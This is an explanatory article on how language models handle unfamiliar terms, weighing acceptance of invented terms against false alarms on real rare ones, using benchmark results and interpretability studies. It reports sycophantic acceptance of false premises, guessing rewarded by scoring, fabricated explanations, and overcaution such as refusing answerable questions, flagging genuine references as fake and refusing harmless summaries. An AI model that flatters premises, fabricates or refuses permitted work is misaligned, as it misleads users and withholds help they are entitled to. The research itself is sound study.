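# When language models doubt real terms: the cost of false alarms in checking for invented concepts

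## What are the two mistakes a model can make about an unfamiliar term?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. Unless the model can search the web or read a document, its ability to use a word depends on how its training text used that word.

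People often ask models about words that rarely appear in the training text. An *unfamiliar term* is a word, phrase, acronym or name that the model recognises weakly or not at all. Some unfamiliar terms are real, such as a piece of dialect, the name of a product released last month, or a company's nickname for one of its own forms. Others are *invented*, meaning that a user, a test author or another model made them up and no community uses them. A model can make two mistakes with unfamiliar terms. It can explain an invented term as though it were in common use, or it can tell someone that a real term does not exist.

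### Questions that take something for granted

The question "Have you fed Anna's cat?" assumes that Anna has a cat, and answering either "yes" or "no" accepts that assumption. A listener who doubts that the cat exists has to object to the question itself. Linguists call such a background assumption a presupposition, but a plainer word is *premise*. The premise that matters here is that the term in a question names something real.

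*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a test built from invented terms, uses two kinds of prompts. Some ask whether a thing exists, without assuming that it does. Others assume it exists and ask where it happened or when somebody first introduced it. A model that answers with a place or a date treats the term as real.

One reason a model grants the premise is sycophancy, which *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes as an excessive tendency to accommodate what the user seems to believe or prefer. Training for human approval can produce it. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with ignorance. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), researchers distinguish the two by waiting until a model has accepted a false premise, then asking it separately whether that premise is true. If the model now labels the premise false, it had the knowledge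 but did not use it.

Invented terms are harder to detect than false facts. If a question assumes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, thousands of sentences about Canberra contradict it. For a word that somebody made up this morning, the only clue is that no text about it exists.

Scoring may also encourage models to guess. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a test that asks for a stranger's birthday and counts only right answers. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns none. The paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), argues that training and evaluation both reward this kind of guessing. A guess about the meaning of a meaningless term can't be right, but a model that has learned to guess when it doesn't know the answer may well do so here too.

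Still, a model is often right to take the user's word. If someone writes that in her office a "blue" is an unpaid invoice, the model should use the word as she does. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* treats deference as one case of a useful behavior, revising replies as new information arrives in the conversation, and warns that training against sycophancy can make a model less responsive to context altogether.

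### The four outcomes

A term is either real or invented, and the reply either expresses doubt about it or treats it as real. *Doubt* here means any wording that questions whether the term is real, from "I don't know this term" to "this does not exist". It describes only the reply, not a state of mind behind it.

| | The model doubts the term | The model goes along with the term |
|---|---|---|
| **The term is invented** | Catch | Miss |
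| **The term is real** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

A model that fails to doubt an invented term makes a *miss*, like a smoke detector that stays silent during a fire, and one that doubts a real term raises a *false alarm*, like a detector set off by burnt toast. A model that doubted every unfamiliar term would never miss, but it would raise a false alarm for each real one. How readily a model should doubt terms therefore depends on how much harm each mistake does.

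Correct acceptance means only that the model treated a real term as real. The model may still explain the term wrongly, and the table has no cell for that error.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), another test of fabricated answers, uses "false acceptance" for going along with an invented name, which is a miss. It uses "false refusal" for declining, for lack of knowledge, to answer a question whose answer is in Wikipedia. This is similar to a false alarm but not the same. For example, one sample question asks who played flute on "Living in the Material World", and a model can decline to answer without suggesting that the record is invented.

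### Real terms that a model may not know

A *rare term* seldom appears in the model's training text. One example is "thible", a northern English dialect word for a stick used to stir porridge. It appears in *Wuthering Heights*, but few people write it now.

A *new term* is one that came into use after the model's training text ended. The World Health Organization announced the name "Covid-19" in February 2020. To a model trained only on text from 2019 or earlier, a worried person's question about Covid-19 would have looked much like a prankster's question about a made-up disease.

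A *local term* is specific to one organisation, document or community. For example, receptionists at a doctors' surgery might use "the lifeboat" to mean the last appointment of the day, which they hold back for emergencies. Local terms are often common words with a private meaning, so a model may recognise the word without detecting that its meaning is unfamiliar.

The missing information would come from a different source in each case. The training text may include a few lines about thibles. A web search would turn up information about a new disease. A model could learn what the lifeboat is only from the receptionists or a document they wrote.

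Test writers need invented terms that look as credible as these. Jung and Gonen split real terms and recombine the parts, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule", and "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". Bang and colleagues combine the names of real species into new ones, such as "Penapis lusitanica", and use language models to invent businesses and products.

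Proving that nobody uses a term is much harder than making one up. Jung and Gonen treat a term as non-existent if it has no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They argue that technical terms and names tend to appear in writing somewhere, and for those the method is reasonable. They also acknowledge that it may label some real terms as non-existent, and that the collection stops in 2023. People can still use a term that is missing from the collection, as is the case with most local terms.

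### "I don't know it" and "it does not exist"

Doubt about a term comes in two main strengths. *Non-recognition* ("I don't know this term") describes the model's own knowledge, so it can be true even when the term is real. *Denial* ("This term does not exist") is a claim about the world, and it is always false when the term is real.

Suppose a man in an evening sewing class asks a chatbot what stitch length he needs for a "sorrel seam", and the chatbot has only his question to work from. A classmate may have made up the phrase to tease him, in which case there is no such seam. Or it may be a local term, his teacher's own name for a seam folded twice and stitched flat.

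The chatbot could accept the phrase and tell him to set the machine to 2.5 millimetres because a sorrel seam has to hold a double fold. If the phrase was a joke, this is a miss, and the invented reason makes the mistake convincing. If the teacher does use the phrase, the chatbot has accepted a real term, though its number could be right only by luck.

The model could say, "There is no such thing as a sorrel seam." That would spare the student the joke if someone had invented the term, but if his teacher had used it as a real term, the statement would be false and he may go back to class believing that he took bad notes.

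A statement of non-recognition, such as "I don't know the term 'sorrel seam'", is true whether or not the term is real. If the teacher does use the phrase, the reply still counts as a false alarm because it questions a real term. But it does fairly little harm, since the user is left without a stitch length but not with a false belief.

The model could reply, "Is that from a pattern, or is it your teacher's name for something?" This reply makes no claim about the term, and the user's answer would supply the one fact needed to settle the matter. He has to send another message, which is no trouble once but becomes tiresome if it happens every time he uses an unusual word.

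The last option is to guess and say so: "I don't recognise 'sorrel seam', but if it means a seam folded twice and stitched flat, 2.5 millimetres is a usual setting." He gets a setting to try and can see which part is the guess, as long as he doesn't miss the "if".

Real replies often mix these responses. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which studies false factual statements rather than invented terms, labels individual phrases instead of whole replies. Its labels are explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise and confirmation, and one reply can contain several. A chatbot that called the sorrel seam "a lovely choice, though less widely documented" would be both praising the term and faintly doubting it, and the man at the sewing machine would probably notice only the praise.

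### What counts as abstention

*Abstention* means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or the question seems faulty. Many tests report an abstention rate, which can hide the difference between a model correctly saying it doesn't know a term and wrongly saying the term doesn't exist.

In *PhantomBench*, a second language model judges whether each reply abstains. Jung and Gonen instruct this judge to count a reply as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty, admits ignorance, objects to the question, requests context, or answers a revised version of the question. Denying that the sorrel seam exists, not recognizing it, and asking the user about it would therefore all count as abstaining, and a guess labeled as a guess very probably would too.

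They also sort abstentions into five kinds. Four involve some hesitation about the term: an expression of uncertainty, a suggestion of a similar term that the user may have meant, a request for context, or a guess at the meaning from the term's parts. In the fifth, which they label "presume", the reply withholds the detail but treats the thing as real. "The sorrel seam has no standard stitch length" would be an example. Such a reply is a miss if the term is invented.

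Bang and colleagues define refusal differently. When their questions concern real subjects, they do not count a reply that tries to correct the question as a refusal. If a model wrongly insists that a real record does not exist, its reply could therefore count as an abstention in one test and a wrong answer in the other. Readers need to know which replies a test counts as abstentions to interpret its abstention figure.

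A *safety refusal* can look like abstention, but the model declines because the request seems harmful. A chatbot that will not discuss the dose of an unfamiliar drug may not have assessed whether the drug exists. Bang and colleagues found something similar in Google's Gemma models, which declined to give information about both real and invented medicines. If a test includes only invented drugs, such a model appears to recognize all of them as invented.

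### Why the pressure to catch inventions grew

In April 2025 people discovered that if they typed a nonsense sentence into Google and added the word "meaning", Google would explain it as an old saying. Android Authority, a technology news site, reported the best-known case, "you can't lick a badger twice". Google's AI Overviews, the automatic answers above the search results, explained it as meaning that nobody can trick the same person twice. The same results page showed that the search had found no match for the exact phrase. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* attributed the failure to the system's assumption that the question was about an established phrase.

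A medical case followed in 2026. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted it in blog posts and preprints (papers not yet reviewed). As she recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the fake research included an explicit statement that it was made up and an acknowledgement thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots still suggested the disease to users, usually after likelier explanations, and a peer-reviewed paper cited it. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in its public record of AI incidents, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the systems involved.

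These failures differ slightly. Nobody had ever written about licking badgers twice, so Google's system made up a meaning. Documents about bixonimania did exist, and the chatbots repeated the claims in them. Bixonimania is now the real name of a well-known hoax, so a model asked about it today should recognise the term and say that the disease isn't real.

Developers and test authors were also encouraging models to express doubt. In September 2025, OpenAI called for the main benchmarks to penalise confident errors more heavily than admissions of uncertainty. BullshitBench, a ranking that Arena publishes, gives its top grade to models that challenge nonsense questions. Doubt is the right response to the badger, the disease and the nonsense questions, so a model that doubted everything would pass on all of them.

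## How often do models doubt terms that are real?

No one seems to have published a figure for how often a current model tells someone that a real but rare word does not exist. Several research teams have measured something close to it, and their rates for doubting real things range from under 1% to 70%. The rates differ partly because the teams tested different kinds of things and counted different replies as doubt.

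The closest study is *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen's collection of invented terms. Most of their paper concerns misses, but they also asked eight models about real terms, which they grouped by how often each occurs in a very large body of text.

### Making things that do not exist

The collection holds 62,411 invented terms and names. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are names of things such as festivals, elections and natural disasters.

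To invent a term, a program takes a real term of up to four words and replaces half of its words with blended words like "entermolecule" or with ordinary ones. Some invented terms therefore contain only real words. In "levamisole dermatitis", levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin, and only the combination is new. For names, the program attaches a distinctive word such as "Wagner" to a stock phrase such as "Battle for" to name a fictional battle.

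Combining real parts at random quite often produces something real. Jung and Gonen started with 109,573 candidates and discarded 31,001 of them (28.3%) because the exact phrase was already in their document collection. Of those, 5,549 occurred more than a thousand times. Some matches are probably accidents, since two words can appear side by side without forming a term. Even so, a test author who skipped this step would have labelled thousands of phrases from real text as invented and marked models down for accepting them.

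A few real terms probably still ended up in the final set of invented terms. Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 2,260 terms from that set with Google Search, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. Excluding those barely changed the results.

### Asking whether a term exists, and asking what it means

Jung and Gonen ran the whole collection on six small models that anyone can download, four of which date from 2024. The models treated invented things as real 16.2% of the time when asked outright whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant.

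Individual models differed widely from those averages. Across all the question types, Gemma 3 12B accepted the invented term in 73.3% of its replies and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. The gap between the two questions also appears in newer commercial models. On a subset of about a thousand terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6.3% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed and 41.6% when asked what they meant.

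The lower figure has two possible explanations. The models may have had the information to recognize the terms as invented but not used it when the question assumed the terms were real. Or a question about whether something exists, which offers "no" as an answer, may lead models to say "no" more often to anything unfamiliar, real or not. Separating these explanations would require measuring how the same change of question affects replies about rare real terms.

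The same problem comes up with specialised models. MedGemma 4B, a version of Gemma that Google trained further on medical material, accepted invented medical terms in 47.2% of its replies, compared with 90.1% for the general version. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, did worse than the general model it came from, accepting invented legal terms in 89.7% of its replies compared with 63.8%. MedGemma may have learned which medical terms exist, or it may have learned to hedge about medicine, in which case a patient asking about a rare but real syndrome would get a less helpful answer.

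### The same questions about real terms

For the comparison, Jung and Gonen drew two groups of real terms and names from their source lists. The rare ones had at most 15 matches in the document collection, and the common ones had at least 500. Each group had about a thousand terms and slightly more names. The eight models were the six small ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OLMo 7B, an open model trained on the same document collection.

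Jung and Gonen plotted each model's abstention rate on inventions against its rate on common real items. A perfect model would abstain on every invention and on nothing real. Many of the models fell in that part of the plot, so they weren't abstaining indiscriminately. But the three models that had looked best on inventions (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common real items. Jung and Gonen suggest that part of these models' strong results may come from a general tendency to abstain. Llama's 7.3% is therefore weaker evidence that it can recognize inventions, though the plot can't be read precisely enough to tell how much weaker.

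They measured how often models abstained in 64 settings, each a combination of a model, a question type and a kind of item (term or name). Settings with more abstention on inventions also tended to have more abstention on rare real items, with a correlation of 0.777, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 would be none. The correlation between abstention on inventions and abstention on common items was only 0.306. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one rate that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, which is about 60% for rare items and 9% for common ones.

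A model that often abstains on made-up terms probably also abstains often on rare real ones, presumably because its training text contained almost nothing about either. This is the most direct evidence that accepting invented terms and doubting real ones are linked mistakes for rare terms, where the link matters most.

The correlation doesn't show how often models doubt real terms. Suppose three models abstain on 30%, 60% and 90% of invented terms, and on 10%, 20% and 30% of rare real ones. The correlation is 1, and each model doubts invented terms three times as often as real ones. If the models instead abstain on 30%, 60% and 90% of the rare terms too, the correlation is still 1, but their abstentions don't help distinguish invented terms from real ones. The correlation of 0.777 could come from rates close to either example. The 64 settings also aren't independent experiments, since each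 of the eight models supplies eight of them.

### What the abstentions looked like

The wording of the abstentions supports the same conclusion as the correlation. Jung and Gonen had a second model sort the abstentions into their five kinds, from an expression of uncertainty to "presume", and then measured how much the mix of kinds differed between groups, on a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance was 0.09 between invented and rare items, and above 0.4 between common items and either of the other groups.

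Common terms drew a larger share of "presume" replies than rare ones. In these replies the model accepts the term but withholds the detail, so they aren't false alarms. An abstention rate will therefore overstate how often a model doubts common terms, and should do so less for rare terms.

All of these figures count any abstention, so they don't show how often models deny that a real term exists. Sorting the abstentions by kind doesn't help much, because the "uncertainty" group includes plain admissions of ignorance as well as doubts about whether the term exists. A smaller problem is that the instruction Jung and Gonen print for the judging model describes the question as one about a "non-existing term". If the judge received that description with real terms too, it may have labelled some replies as more doubtful than they were.

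A model that abstains can still make false claims in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model abstained on an invented concept. In 23 of them the model went on to make specific claims about something related, and 11 of those (17.2% of the 64) contained information that was false or that concerned something else that doesn't exist. For example, Mistral 7B said that the "Delta Air train crash" was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. If a model replied this way about a rare real term, a person could doubt that the term is real and also believe a false claim about something related.

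### Real and invented bacteria

Bacteria ought to be a good place to find the missing rate of doubt about real terms, because official registries settle which species exist and many real species are very obscure. Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked 57 models how much they knew about 200 invented names in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*. The names ranged from the implausible "Silver Pine" to "Luminaricella splendens", which follows the rules of bacterial naming. Models had to rate their knowledge as limited, intermediate or extensive, and in two of the three versions of the question they could also answer "NA", for no information.

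The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge of an invented bacterium on at most 0.5% of prompts, and the worst did so on about 65%. If claiming "limited" knowledge also counts as a mistake, the range becomes 0.5% to 92%. An answer of "NA" gets full marks, so a model that answered "NA" to every name would rank first.

Münch and colleagues also asked models about thousands of real species, but the answers they describe for this part are limited, moderate and extensive, with no option for saying that the species is unknown. They then calculated how closely each model's claimed knowledge followed the number of Google results for the species' name. This is a sensible way to check whether a model claims more knowledge of well-known species such as *E. coli* than of obscure ones, but it can't show how often the model would have doubted that the obscure ones were real.

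### Declining to answer about real subjects

In April 2025, Bang and colleagues published false refusal rates for thirteen models that are now outdated. They had a language model write 5,000 short questions from well-made Wikipedia pages. They assumed that a model should be able to answer these questions, because developers nearly always train on Wikipedia, so they counted declining for lack of knowledge as a false refusal. They also measured how often each model's answers were wrong and, in a separate test, how often it accepted an invented name.

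| Model | Declined an answerable question | Wrong when it answered | Accepted an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 42.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, the two best-known models on the list, show most clearly the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and giving right ones. Out of a hundred questions, Llama gave about 12 wrong answers and 32 right ones, and declined the rest. GPT-4o gave about 43 wrong answers and 53 right ones. Whether having fewer wrong answers justifies having fewer right ones depends on how bad a wrong answer is for the person asking.

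The two 70B versions of Llama make a cleaner comparison because they are the same size and both come from Meta. Between version 3.1 and version 3.3, false refusals fell from 52.0% to 20.0%, while acceptance of invented names rose from 24.0% to 40.8%. Meta's changes made the model answer more often, whether the term was real or invented.

Still, the two rates don't always move together. Claude 3 Sonnet declined questions about real things as often as Llama 3.1 405B did, but it accepted more than five times as many invented names. Models evidently differ in how well they distinguish real names from invented ones, and not only in how readily they decline to answer.

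How often GPT-4o accepted invented names also varied with the type of name. It accepted 65.9% of the invented species and medicines, which Bang and colleagues had made by mixing real names, and 18.7% of the invented businesses, events and products. A single acceptance rate for invented names therefore depends heavily on how many of each type the test contains.

The figures in the first column don't measure how often models doubt real terms. They include cases where the model recognises the subject but has forgotten a detail, and they leave out denial, the most harmful kind of false alarm. The results do bear on rare terms, because the Llama and Claude models declined more often when the question came from an obscure page, judged by how central the page is in Wikipedia's network of links.

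### Where false alarms almost disappear

The results of three studies from 2026 are much more encouraging. Each study tests whether models catch false premises and includes a control in which the premise is sound.

Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as shopping and recommendation assistants. For the control, they used 400 pairs of requests that differed in one detail. In one version of a pair, a user who wants brunch on Sunday morning asks whether a restaurant called First Watch will be open at ten. In the faulty version, the user says that First Watch is closed on Sundays and asks for somewhere else. The assistant has the opening hours, which show that the restaurant opens at seven on Sundays.

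The models wrongly criticised 24 of 4,400 sound requests, or 0.55%. They caught the fault in 2,176 of the 4,400 faulty ones, a little under half. Chen and colleagues counted as criticism any claim that something in the request was missing, contradictory, impossible to check or out of bounds, so a narrow definition doesn't explain the low false-alarm rate.

They also found that a miss doesn't always mean the model failed to notice the faulty premise. Seven of the models produced reasoning text that the researchers could read. In 27% of the cases where that reasoning identified a faulty premise, the final answer didn't mention it. Models may therefore express doubt in their final answers much less often than in their reasoning.

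Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FPCO-Dialog*, ran a similar test with pictures, showing 1,080 photographs to 20 models that can process images and asking ten questions about each one. The first three questions described the object correctly. From the fourth on, the description got one thing wrong, such as calling a train a bus. When the description was correct, the models needlessly corrected it between 1.0% and 1.3% of the time. When it was wrong, they corrected about 56% of errors about what the object was, 41% of errors about its visible properties, and only 15% of errors about where it was. This count is narrower than the one in *RPCBench* because it includes only explicit corrections and replies that plainly used the right description instead. It probably leaves out replies that merely sounded unsure.

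The remaining control comes from an audit of the small model that Apple lets app developers run directly on its devices. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) asked the model 150 answerable questions, and it declined or challenged one of them (0.7%). That figure covers both non-recognition and denial, because the grading program counts refusals to answer as well as objections to the premise. The model also confidently answered 69.1% of 110 questions built on false premises.

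These results come from controls that gave models little reason to doubt, so they don't show that developers could safely push models to doubt more. The controls used restaurants with listed hours, trains in plain view, and questions that the auditors chose because they could be answered, all of which are very different from "thible" or the receptionists' "lifeboat". In the recommendation and picture tests, the evidence was also in the conversation. The controls do rule out the worry that models catch false premises by objecting to everything, but they provide little evidence about how models treat rare terms.

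The Apple model shows why a low rate on one task may not hold on another. Pandey and colleagues also asked it to summarise 310 harmless texts, including emails and news items, and it refused 57 of them (18.4%), while three comparable small models refused none. Those refusals aren't doubt about a term, but anyone who had seen only the 0.7% would have expected the model to hardly ever refuse.

### Real papers that models call fake

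Models doubt real things much more often when those things are specific and the model has only its training to go on. The best figures concern academic references. Language models often make up plausible references, and GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, found fabricated ones in 53 of the papers that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2025. People have since started using models to check reference lists, which means asking a model about thousands of titles and author lists, most of them genuine.

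In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked twelve language models to judge whether references were genuine. The models saw one reference at a time and could not look it up. Most of the genuine references were papers from five major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The faulty ones included complete inventions, real titles with the wrong authors, and real papers with an altered venue or title.

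| Model | Real references flagged as faulty | Faulty references caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.4% | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 91.1% |

A model could also answer "uncertain", and Kim and colleagues left those verdicts out of both columns. The percentages for real references therefore count only those the model definitely flagged, which makes them the closest available measure of how often models deny that a real paper exists. The measure is imperfect because a model may flag a real reference when the year or venue looks wrong, without disputing that the paper exists.

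Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 look about equal in the right-hand column because they caught nearly the same share of faulty references, but DeepSeek flagged more than four times as many real ones. DeepSeek's catch rate is close to what a checker would get by calling most references fake.

The task may be part of the reason these rates are so much higher than the roughly 1% in the controls. A request to check a reference suggests that something could be wrong with it, and the same model might accept the same paper without comment if someone mentioned it in passing. The other likely reason is that the models had to rely on memory. Conference papers are fairly well documented, but few people write about any particular one, so a model may have learned little about who wrote it and where it appeared. Most of the models were also too quick to flag real papers published after the training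 data ended.

It is hard to say how far this applies to terms. A reference has a title, several authors, a venue and a year, which give a model more to recognise than a two-word term does, but also more that can look wrong. Many rare terms appear far less often in the training text than a paper from a major conference, so the figures for references may well understate how often models doubt real terms. On the other hand, people who ask what a term means usually aren't asking whether it exists, which may make models less likely to doubt it.

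These false alarms already affect people. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications before review. The organisers also reported a significant rate of false positives, where the checker flagged a real reference as fake. Kim and colleagues conclude that a person has to check every flag, and that the amount of work depends on how many flags are false.

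## Why is a rare term hard to tell from an invented one?

A language model stores what it learns about terms in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its text predictions. It has no list of real words to check a term against. Each time a term appears in the training text, some of the parameters shift slightly. A common term shifts them many thousands of times, a rare one such as "thible" perhaps a handful of times, and a newly invented one not at all. The model therefore has almost as little information about the rare term as about the invented one, which fits the correlation that Jung and Gonen found between abstaining on invented terms and abstaining on rare real ones.

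### Rare facts and the long tail

Most facts in a large body of text appear only a few times. Researchers call these facts the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks facts from most to least common. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how models lose or distort such facts, both during training and afterwards.

The classic evidence comes from models that are now long out of date. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were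 ten thousand.

Models do worse on questions about rare facts, and Kandpal and colleagues had two reasons to think this isn't just because the questions are harder. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, where the models did worst. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had also done badly on them.

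They also found that when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject alone no longer predicted whether the model would be right. A model can therefore have seen a name often without having learned the fact somebody wants.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested models on about 14,000 questions and measured each subject's popularity by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Size helped mainly with popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than BLOOM had, to do well on rare facts through size alone.

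### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models have narrowed the gap in their knowledge of rare facts, mostly because they are bigger. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity and found that accuracy still rises steadily as the number of parameters multiplies. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, apart from a difference small enough to be due to chance. Li's explanation is that better training can fit reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but a model has to store a fact like the year a student contest began because it can't work it out by reasoning.

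Li is referring to Hackergame, an annual computer security competition at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognized Hackergame but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Models can now recall more obscure facts, but even one with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist whose papers had 10 to 50 citations.

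A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model never stored the fact, though. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't produce on request. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the answer and checked whether it could supply the answer. To test recall, they asked about the same fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

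GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Recall failed most often for obscure facts, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro show.

| | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
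| Gain in recall from reasoning first | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

When a strong model gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, then, the usual problem is recall. The same may be true of many rare terms. If so, "What is a thible?" is a worse prompt than "My gran stirred the porridge with a thible", which is much closer to the text the model learned from. This is a guess, because Calderon and colleagues tested facts rather than terms, but it would be easy to check.

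Wikipedia facts are also far from the rarest, and page views may understate how hard the obscure ones are. *Think Before You Link* (2026), a study of how well models match names to the right encyclopedia entry, found that performance dropped more steeply for subjects with sparse database records and few language editions than page views would have suggested. I expect failures of recall to matter most for terms with a modest written record, and missing knowledge to matter most for words like "thible".

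Not every model shows the pattern. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), Llama 4 Scout produced only 6% to 8% of the expected facts at every level of popularity, so obscurity made little difference. A model can also seem ignorant of a term when it is only reluctant to answer. Li estimates that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in models with heavy safety training.

Reasoning before answering helps models recall obscure facts, but it doesn't clearly help them reject invented terms. When Jung and Gonen asked models what invented terms meant, DeepSeek-R1 32B, a reasoning model, accepted 67% of them, a higher share than five of the six small models in their main test did. GPT-OSS 20B accepted 41% at medium reasoning and 55% at low, although about a fifth of its replies at medium were cut off before reaching an answer. The reasoning that helps a model recall a rare term may also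 lead it to make up a believable meaning for an invented one.

### How a familiar name changes what happens inside a model

Researchers need access to a model's parameters to see how it processes a name internally. Most of this evidence therefore comes from small open models, and the strongest models may work differently.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder breaks such a list down into a few patterns, called features, from a large set. Many features correspond to something a person can name.

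In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to whether a model knows about a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four kinds of name, they found one feature active almost only on known names and another active almost only on unknown ones.

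The unknown names came from Wikidata too, so they belonged to real players, films, cities and songs. The "unknown" feature was also active on Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, and on "20 Angry Men", an altered version of a real film title. It was more active than usual on real songs that came out after the models' training ended. So the feature separates names that a model can answer questions about from names that it can't. These results give no evidence that it separates an obscure real player from an invented one.

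Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features while the models were answering. When they turned up the "unknown" feature, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature made refusals much less common. Turning up the "known" feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions.

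These experiments show that the features help cause the refusals. However, the experiments required strong steering, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, so a single feature may not have as much control in a much larger model.

Turning up the "unknown" feature also reduced how much later parts of the model drew on the name, even when the name was well known. Those parts retrieve facts about the name. If a rare term barely registers as familiar, the model might therefore lose access to the little it has stored about the term, which would make the recall problem worse. Nobody has shown this for rare terms, but it fits both sets of results.

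### Declining by default

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. By default, a circuit (a group of connected features) leads the model to say it lacks the information to answer. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress this circuit, so the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate those features, so the model declines.

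The researchers could reverse this. When they activated the "known answer" features artificially, the model said quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess.

If models treat unfamiliar terms the way they treat unfamiliar people, a model can doubt a term without detecting any sign that somebody invented it. Doubt would be the default, and some terms would be too unfamiliar to switch it off. The model could therefore doubt a rare but real word like "thible" as easily as a nonsense word.

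The circuit can also make the opposite error. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model knows nothing else about the person, and the model then makes something up. GPT-4o's answers about Hackergame look like this kind of error, although nobody traced what happened inside the model. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

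Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a different order of events in ten open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model begins its reply, it has a score for every possible opening. They compared the highest score for an opening such as "I don't know" with the highest score for any other opening. About 98% of the time, the higher of the two matched what the model went on to do.

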